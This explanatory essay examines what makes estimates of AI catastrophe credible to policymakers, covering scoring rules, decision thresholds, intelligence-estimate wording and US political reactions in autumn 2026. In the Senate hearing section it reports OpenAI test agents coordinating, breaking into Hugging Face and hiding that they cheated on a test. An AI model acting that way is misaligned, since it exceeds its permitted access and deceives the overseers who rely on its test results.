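# What makes probability estimates of AI catastrophe credible to policymakers

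## What a probability of AI catastrophe means and when it deserves weight

An estimate of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is someone's judgment, given as a percentage, of how likely AI is to cause harm on an enormous scale. AI researchers, company heads and forecasters publish these estimates, which are informally called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. The term spread from online forums to mainstream news coverage in 2023. Officials now have to decide how much weight to give these estimates when they write rules for AI companies or spend public money on safety.

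Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes insiders whose figures range from 10% to 99.99%. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can compare these figures with a past rate. Governments have faced versions of this problem before, with intelligence estimates, climate projections, epidemic models and reactor safety studies. How officials used those numbers is useful evidence about how they will, and should, use numbers about AI.

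### What a person claims by saying "10%"

For events that recur, a probability can be a rate. If a certain type of pump fails in 3 of every 1,000 starts, its probability of failing on a given start is 0.3%. Statisticians call this the frequentist reading, and it doesn't work for events without precedent. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a frequentist may give a probability of zero to an event that does not appear in the data, while a Bayesian starts from a prior judgement and revises it as evidence comes in. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) report that almost all scholars of existential risk accept the Bayesian reading, but that some policymakers, notably in public health, still look down on it. Part of the official resistance to estimates of AI catastrophe is therefore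 an objection to subjective probability in general.

A probability can be subjective without being arbitrary. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, argues that outside a few settings such as dice and lotteries, there is no true probability for a forecaster to get right. It will either rain or not, but we can take all the days a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about 70% of them. On that reading, a person who puts AI catastrophe at 10% claims that about one in ten of the things they believe to this degree will come true. This claim is as much about the person's judgement as about AI, and it can be false.

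A probability estimate can also be more exact than the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks why anyone's degree of belief in a given amount of warming should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. One remedy is to give a range. Another is to use an official list of terms, each tied to a range, as the UN's climate panel does with "very unlikely" for 0–10%. Readers often misunderstand both. Rowe and Beard observe that policymakers and journalists tend to turn a range back into a single number, or to read a wide range as ignorance and drop the subject, even when a high upper bound is reason for concern.

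### The same person, several numbers

Much of the apparent disagreement about p(doom) comes from people answering different questions.

A catastrophe is harm above some threshold, which varies between sources. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Some forecasting tournaments set it at the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Extinction is the death of all or nearly all people. "Existential catastrophe" covers extinction and also futures in which people survive but permanently lose control or potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and surveys several rival definitions. Because these terms cover different outcomes, someone who gives 20% for a catastrophe and someone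 who gives 3% for extinction may agree about the risks.

A probability of harm also depends on how many events it covers. Suppose each conversation with an AI system has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to serious harm. The risk to any one user is negligible, but over a billion independent conversations, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%.

A probability of catastrophe also depends on the period it covers. A constant risk of 0.5% a year comes to about 5% over ten years and 31% over seventy-five. Yet the best-known survey question on the subject has no date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the question asks for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ranged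 from 0% to 70%. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists other readings, including death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death soon after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if superintelligence arrives, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 50%, can honestly answer 20% if the question assumes its arrival, or about 10% if the question asks about catastrophe from superintelligence by 2040.

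The assumption about policy is the easiest to overlook and the most damaging for an official to get wrong. Rowe and Beard treat the estimates they review as assuming roughly "business as usual" unless the estimator states otherwise. They also note that a high estimate can prompt efforts that make the event less likely. A conditional forecast avoids this problem by giving the probability if a particular policy or event occurs. For example, a forecaster might put the risk at 3% if governments require outside testing of AI systems and at 15% if they do not. If the forecaster thinks the two equally likely, the overall estimate is 9%. A minister deciding whether to require testing needs the two conditional estimates, because the 9% doesn't show how much the policy would change the risk. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks for this kind of estimate, "action-conditional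 doom".

### Credibility, and confidence in a number

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. Probability estimates need a similar distinction between perceived and warranted credibility. Perceived credibility is how far officials believe an estimate and act on it. Warranted credibility is how far the estimate deserves belief, given its evidence, method and record. Raising one can lower the other. Rowe and Beard describe how Martin Hellman, who studied the risk of nuclear war, deliberately understated his probability because he thought more people would take a lower figure seriously.

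Whether a probability estimate warrants credibility is a separate question from how high it is. Suppose you examine a coin, find it ordinary, and put the chance of heads at 50%. You also say 50% for a stranger's coin you have never seen, because you have no reason to favour either side. Each coin then lands heads three times in a row. Your estimate for the coin you examined stays at about 50%. For the stranger's coin, if you began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the standard calculation raises your estimate to 80%. The two estimates started out equal, but the first had a stronger basis. Analytic confidence describes how strong the basis for a probability is and how far new information could move it.

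In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analytic confidence into three parts. Reliability of evidence is how much a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than prior assumptions. Range of reasonable opinion is how much informed people could differ. Responsiveness is how much the estimate is likely to change with further work in the time available.

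Their cases show these parts affecting decisions in ways that probability alone would not predict. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could offer only low confidence because he could find none of the programme's other components. Bush declined to strike. The reactor was years from producing weapons material, so waiting carried little risk and might reveal much more. In 2011 President Obama ordered the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, although analysts were less certain about who lived there than Hayden had been about the reactor's purpose. By then the analysts had run out of practical ways to find out more.

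Estimates of AI catastrophe score poorly on reliability and range, but their responsiveness is harder to judge. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that more study often does little to change estimates on very speculative questions in the time available, such as the chance of war between two great powers by a given year. If that holds for AI, low confidence in the estimates is a poor argument for delay.

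### Why a track record cannot settle the headline number

A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time. Scholars disagree about whether officials are usually too certain or not certain enough, as Friedman (2025) recounts in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, can be calculated for a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

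Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe by some date a 1% chance, another gives it 20%, and no catastrophe occurs. Under a squared-error score, where lower is better, the first scores 0.0001 (0.01²) and the second 0.04 (0.2²). The second score is 400 times the first, but this gap is very weak evidence of which forecast was better. If the true risk had been 20%, there would still have been an 80% chance of no catastrophe, and the forecaster who was wrong would then have had the better score. An official who initially thought either forecast equally likely to be the better one should now think it about 55% likely that the lower one was (0.99 divided by the sum of 0.99 and 0.80). Reaching odds of twenty to one would take about fifteen such outcomes in a row on separate, comparable questions. Forecasts of extinction could not be scored if it happened, because nobody would be left to score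 them.

The Brier score also penalizes forecasts of zero or near zero too lightly when the event occurs, as *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) shows. If a catastrophe happened, someone who had called it impossible would score 1, and someone who had given it a 1% chance would score 0.98. Averaging scores across questions also hides skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) compares two imaginary forecasters on 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. One predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin flips, and averages about 0.125. The other has no skill at predicting rare events but does somewhat better on the coin flips, and gets the better average, about 0.1.

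Seismologists have the same difficulty, even with far more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tests whether scores can tell forecasts apart on grids of 2,000 to 20,000 cells, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event. It recommends checking, before looking at any outcome, whether the expected amount of data could separate the forecasts, and forecasts of AI catastrophe fail that check.

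A good record on short-run questions helps screen out forecasters who are careless with probabilities, but so far it has not shown which of the careful ones to believe about existential risk by the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Their accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk.

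### When a number should change a decision

Officials usually need to know only whether the probability is above or below a threshold, which depends on the decision they are making.

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth of its current level, and the government values the loss from a catastrophe at $10 trillion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the general relationship that expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. If the current probability is p, the measure reduces expected loss by p × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or p × $1 trillion, so it breaks even when p is 1%.

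| Probability of catastrophe | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $4 billion | –$6 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | 0 |
| 2% | $20 billion | +$10 billion |
| 12% | $120 billion | +$110 billion |

A disagreement about the probability of catastrophe affects a policy choice only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. If that threshold is between 0.4% and 2%, two advisers who estimate 2% and 12% would support the same choice, while two who estimate 0.4% and 2% would support different ones, even though their estimates are closer together.

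The other inputs deserve as much suspicion as p. If the measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 10%, and estimates of 2% and 12% lead to opposite decisions. The value of the loss is a moral choice as well as an economic one, and $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the world's yearly output, is far too low for extinction. Raising only the loss to $1,000 trillion lowers the break-even probability to 0.01%. Almost any published estimate would then favour the measure, and the decision would depend mainly on whether it works.

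In the plain calculation, a shaky 2% and a solid 2% give the same expected saving, and most decision theorists think they should. Analytic confidence matters when waiting is possible. Suppose the 2% is an even bet between 0.4% and 3.6%, and a study could reveal which is right before any harm is done. Acting now yields $10 billion on average. Studying first yields $26 billion if the answer is 3.6% and nothing if it is 0.4%, an average of $13 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $3 billion, whereas it would be worth nothing if the 2% were solid.

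An estimate has appropriate influence when it changes the decisions it should, and by no more than its basis justifies. Officials can give an estimate too little weight by ignoring a rough number that is well above the threshold for action, or too much by treating a gut feeling as a measurement because it is stated precisely.

### Four cues

Few officials can judge the technical argument behind an estimate, so they rely on other signs of its credibility. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, signs of interest or bias, and their past record. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers much the same list as questions to ask. For probability estimates, these fit into four cues: source, method, track record and disagreement. Any of the four can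 make an estimate seem more credible without being a good reason to trust it more.

Source covers who produced the number, their standing, and their stake in it. The stake can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. The direction of the bias is less obvious with AI, because the head of an AI company might gain from either alarm or calm.

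An estimate's method is how someone arrived at the number. In the least formal method, a single expert thinks hard and names a figure. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing probabilities from several experts and combining them by a rule such as taking the mean or median. A risk model splits the harm into steps, estimates each one and combines the results. Outsiders can inspect the steps even if they cannot check every input, which gives them some protection against a polished speaker who only sounds well prepared.

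Goldman considers track record perhaps the best evidence a novice can have for judging experts, because novices can eventually check claims that only experts could assess when they were made. Only a specialist can say today whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Most catastrophe forecasts can't be checked this way, so officials must rely on the forecasters' records on other questions.

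Agreement and disagreement among experts are the cues that people most often misread. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who merely repeat a teacher add none, however many there are. Kauk reports that 241 AI models, given the survey question quoted above, converged on a median of 10%, with far less spread than the human researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo published human opinion. Wide disagreement is no reason to discard a set of estimates unless they fall on both sides of the threshold that matters for the decision. The researchers' estimates range from 0% to 70%, on both sides of the 1% threshold in the example above, so an official facing that choice would have to ask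 which researchers had the better grounds.

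## AI insiders' estimates before American officials in autumn 2026

Between September and December 2026, American officials had to respond in public to warnings from people who build AI that it could cause human extinction. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within three days the post had more than 150 million views.

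Officials had two reasons to listen to Coxon. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He had also given up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

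Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 AI safety paper with future Anthropic founder Dario Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

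None of these remarks contained a probability. "Could kill us all" is true whether the chance is 1% or 60%. Coxon's sentence was also a claim about what AI developers believe, which he was better placed to know than the chance of extinction. So officials first reacted to a possibility that insiders took seriously, and they got most of the numbers from the press.

### The figures in circulation

The day after Coxon's post, Scribner collected estimates that well-known figures in AI had already given. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) added newer estimates from Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field.

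| Speaker | Estimate | Outcome | Period stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | p(doom) | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, on CNN in August | 10–20% | p(doom) | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, to the BBC in September | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI wipes out humanity | A decade |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade |
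| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) | None |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) | None |

Only Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's September remark include both an outcome and a period, and their period is longer than Coxon's. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is about 4% over the first four, so a reader who applies Hubinger's figure to Coxon's "end of the decade" more than doubles the estimated risk for that period.

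Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and offering a "gut feeling". LeCun disagrees with him about the danger but also calls any guess a wild one. Hinton's remark is a reason to treat the 10–20% figure as uncertain, but not to lower it, because a gut feeling can just as easily be too low. His later phrase, "not unreasonable", means only that an informed person could hold that view, which is a weaker claim than an estimate.

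The $10 billion safety measure in the earlier example was worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe was above 1%. Every estimate in the table is at least ten times that, so an official who accepted any of them would have found the measure worthwhile without having to choose between Amodei's and Musk's. The argument in Washington was about whether to take such estimates seriously at all.

### Congress

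By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pressed for his bipartisan bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that a person could operate. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee.

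Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that the issue was "so straightforward" because everyone, "including the industry, wants to be regulated". Businesses usually resist regulation, so he took the companies' request for it as a sign that the problem was real.

Coxon's resignation also seems to have influenced Congress. By 10 September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were working on a joint safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people who knew of the talks said the resignation had largely motivated the bill. This links the warning directly to legislation, but the sources are unnamed and they credited the resignation, not an estimate.

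In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited the extinction warnings to support the case he was already making in his inquiry.

A Democratic ranking member, the minority party's leader on a House or Senate committee, spoke to Solender anonymously and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The member added that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility.

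A reasonable argument supports that rule. Suppose half the visitors to the member's office are careful with evidence and half are not. Careful visitors bring an extreme warning in 1% of meetings, and careless ones in 10%. Then only about 9% of extreme warnings come from careful visitors. But a member who relies on this argument alone will also turn away a careful visitor who is right about a coming catastrophe.

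Anyone applying the rule also confuses an extreme outcome with an extreme probability. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance expects it not to happen. Martin Hellman had this kind of reaction in mind when he understated his estimate of the risk of nuclear war. Even so, the ranking member supported a select committee on AI, partly because the member's staff would then not have to learn the subject.

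Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency about AI. The House had four days of business left before the November midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

### The Pentagon and the White House

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, responded to Coxon at an industry conference on 10 September. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes him describing a "doom loop" of worries about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". Michael treated the warning as a mood people get caught up in. He said the free market and companies working with each other and with government could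 reduce the harms, but he didn't say how likely he thought those harms were.

Michael had a stake too, because he had helped lead negotiations with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models. After those talks failed, the Pentagon declared the company a threat to the American supply chain, and Anthropic sued. By the time Michael spoke, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

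President Trump was asked the same day whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried about losing the AI race to China, and put the American lead at about a year.

Two days later, Amodei published an essay calling for oversight, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to their request for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to any approval process that would replace product liability.

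Trump's response on 14 September was harsher. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes a series of posts in which the president called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, all of which he calls hoaxes. A supporter who already believed that those were hoaxes could dismiss the new warning on partisan grounds without examining it. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the week before that the alarm was a "psyop", a coordinated effort to manipulate opinion, linked to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

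Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he, at least, was not taking part in a "hoax" or "psyop", because few people give up pay to spread a story they think is false. It is much weaker evidence that he was right. Insiders who resign in public are also a skewed sample, because the most worried employees have the strongest reason to leave. Hubinger and Marks stayed, but they worked at the same company as Coxon and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from two outsiders would be. An official would need a survey to learn what AI researchers in general believe.

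### The Senate hearing of 30 September

On 29 September, AI executives at the White House signed a voluntary safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding". The next day, Hawley chaired a Senate homeland security subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined.

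One of the five witnesses was Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. He told the senators that AI companies were trying to automate the whole process of AI research. He puts their chance of succeeding by the end of 2028 at about 50%, which he calls a personal guess (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

Kokotajlo's figure is the probability of automated research, not of catastrophe. He thinks automated research would make catastrophe more likely, because people would have to rely on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing. To calculate the probability of catastrophe, an official would also need the risk with automated research and the risk without it, which he did not give in his spoken testimony. If those were 20% and 2%, for example, the overall risk would be 11%.

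His estimate has a great advantage over those in the table because people will be able to check by January 2029 whether AI research has been automated, provided that he says beforehand what would count. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, gave the senators a similar date but no probability, saying that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

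Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, calls the Hugging Face break-in the hearing's central example. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test. Senators could question Painter about a record of past events, but could only ask Kokotajlo why he believed his estimate.

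Hawley proposed a remedy that did not require a probability estimate. He wanted companies to be liable for reckless design ("if you break it, you pay for it"). Liability gives a company a reason to estimate the risk itself, because it will have to pay if it is wrong. But liability works badly for the disasters in the September warnings, because no company could pay for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and nobody would be left to sue after extinction.

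Other Republicans talked about China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst of Iowa. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had the same worry. This objection concerns how much of the risk an American slowdown would remove, not how large the risk is. If China would build the same systems a year later, slowing American companies would achieve little even if the risk is high. Gallego disputed that premise, doubting that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked.

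Democrats on the subcommittee mostly asked for mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey warned that voluntary commitments could be "empty declarations". Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut promoted a bill he had sponsored with Hawley that would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents such as loss of control. The bill would be a sensible response to a rough estimate of the risk, because the testing would help produce a better estimate.

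### The New York City Council hearing of 5 October

All 51 members of the New York City Council sat as a single committee on 5 October, for the first time since 2022, to consider ten AI bills. Coxon testified voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, appeared remotely under subpoena. Coxon thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control "on the current path", and that this "could end in human extinction" (Stan, 2026, *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*). Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

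Coxon had now given a probability for loss of control, but he still said only that extinction "could" happen. His estimate also assumed "the current path". To judge the ten bills, the Council also needed an estimate of the risk if it passed them.

Leaving the companies they described did not make the former employees neutral. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June after it signed a Pentagon contract he opposed, and told the Council that he had felt ashamed of working at Google, according to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Kokotajlo's nonprofit exists to forecast and warn about AI. None of this shows that their estimates were too high, but an official would want to know such things about any expert witness.

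The New York City Council had also arranged for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to testify under oath. The companies' policy staff could not quantify the worst-case risk. SpaceX's AI company did not appear despite a subpoena, and Council Speaker Julie Menin planned to take it to court.

Anthropic's representatives had no figure to offer, even though Amodei had given a range of 10–25%. They may have thought that no honest figure was available, which is roughly Hinton's view. They may also have feared that a number given under oath would be used in a lawsuit. In either case, officials should not treat the lack of an estimate as a low estimate. Without a figure from Anthropic, the Council was left relying on people who had lost access to the evidence. The companies could examine their unreleased models, while Turner had been gone for months and Coxon for about four weeks.

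Menin was already promoting her package of bills on 25 September, when *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) covered it. Testimony began ten days later, so the witnesses' figures did not prompt the bills.

### Whose interest an alarming estimate serves

On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. He argued that these requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and smaller developers cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

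Sacks had made the same accusation long before Coxon resigned, so the warnings of autumn 2026 could not have led him to this view. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) recounts in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

The self-interest objection is a good reason to discount a company's estimate. If Amodei would say 10–25% whether or not he believed it, an official learns nothing from his figure. But an official who discounts it is left with whatever they would have believed without it, and has no new reason to think the risk is small. The objection is also stronger against a proposed law than against an estimate, because audits could burden small firms unfairly even if the danger were as great as Amodei thinks.

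Some evidence suggests that the company's leaders mean what they say. Amodei replied to critics in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). He also said in November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, a real but modest sacrifice. Albergotti, drawing on years of covering companies, concluded that Clark and Amodei were not faking, though this is only one reporter's impression. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of self-interest on the other side too, since Sacks and some of his White House colleagues came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles.

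Sacks and Trump both found the warnings suspect, though they took opposite views of whether regulation would serve the companies' interest. Sacks argued that it would protect the big companies, while Trump asked why their chief executives would want rules that could cripple them. If asking for regulation counts against speakers whether they stand to gain or lose from it, then their interest does not affect the judgment.

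Kokotajlo offered the senators a more useful test. He said that if the companies really slow down, progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI will fall below its trend. An official could check that without judging anyone's motives, if the companies disclosed enough about their work.

### Laws and public statements by December

Congress passed no AI safety law in the three months after Coxon's post. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterms had "essentially shut" by 16 September. Talks among Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had begun with the resignation, but on 29 September *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan negotiations had stalled. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) judged that in late September the only step Congress could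 plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. On 2 December VandeHei and Allen summed up the outcome as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

The companies' White House commitment was voluntary. Sanders's pause, Hawley's liability rule and Lieu's kill switch remained proposals. Democrats did well in the midterms, and many members of the new Congress wanted stricter rules. But Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who favoured light regulation.

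Public statements changed more easily than laws. In November, Oz Amram published a tracker of what members of Congress had said about existential risk from AI. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members (a little over a quarter of the House) in the next Congress whose statements took catastrophic risk seriously enough to earn an A or a B.

These counts are rough. Amram used his own rating system and had Claude, an Anthropic product, do the first round of grading. He then checked nearly every senator but was less thorough with the House. The tracker has no count from before September on the same rubric, so it cannot show how many members changed their minds. A senator can earn a good grade without accepting any particular probability or voting for anything.

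Nobody can say how much of the official response was due to the estimates, because too much else happened at the same time. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the government for a way to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In one week in September, an insider gave up his equity, his colleagues published new figures, and the largest companies endorsed a slower pace. An election was less than two months away, and the parties were already divided over AI.

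Amodei's and Musk's percentages were public before Coxon wrote anything, so they cannot by themselves explain why Congress reacted that week. Isolating the effect of a number would require comparing similar officials who received the same warning from the same person, some with the number and some without.

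## Numbers, words and confidence in intelligence estimates

American intelligence analysts have argued since the 1950s about whether to give officials probabilities in words or in numbers. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint report by the intelligence agencies for senior officials, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

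Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant by it. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that one had meant about 20%, another 80%, and the rest something in between. This troubled him more than the chairman's misreading, because the board had been issuing estimates for five months and its members might never have agreed on what any of them meant.

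"Serious possibility" has no settled meaning that analysts could learn. In the CIA survey *Def of Estimative Expressions*, the most common reading of the phrase was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff, but only about half of each group came within ten points of its most common answer. Respondents agreed much more on "better than even chance", with 78% of analysts and 87% of policy staff within ten points of 60%.

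Paul Christiano's reference to a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI is vague in the same way. One senator could read it as 2% and another as 40%, and both could quote him in support of the same bill without realizing that they disagree about the risk.

Kent and Max Foster drew up a chart that assigned odds to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about twelve. They kept the word "possible" for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the chart gave ordinary language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent gave up on getting people to agree on a vocabulary and spent the next decade nagging them individually.

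### The official scale

American intelligence agencies now have the kind of list Kent wanted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
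| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

This scale would work badly for AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% falls within "very unlikely", a phrase that would reassure most officials, although 10% is ten times the break-even point for the $10 billion safety measure in the earlier example. The scale also has no term for anything below 1%, so an analyst who kept to it could not express the difference between a 0.5% risk of extinction and a 0.0001% risk, even though the two could justify very different policies.

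ODNI treats confidence separately from likelihood. Analysts may give a judgment a confidence level, such as "high", based on the logic and evidence behind it and how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not ended the confusion. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, found in 2019 that agencies still disagreed about what justified high or low confidence in a judgment, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. As a nonsensical example, the researchers imagined an analyst saying that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but giving that judgment low confidence.

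Michael Hayden's briefing on the Syrian reactor paired near-certainty with low confidence. This made sense because he had little direct evidence of a wider weapons programme. The combination is much stranger if low confidence means that new information could easily change the estimate. Someone who is 97% sure can expect at most a 6% chance that further study will lower their estimate to 50% or less. If the chance were higher, their estimate should already be below 97%. A confidence level is useful to an official only if the analyst explains which kind of confidence they mean.

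### Whether numbers mislead the officials who read them

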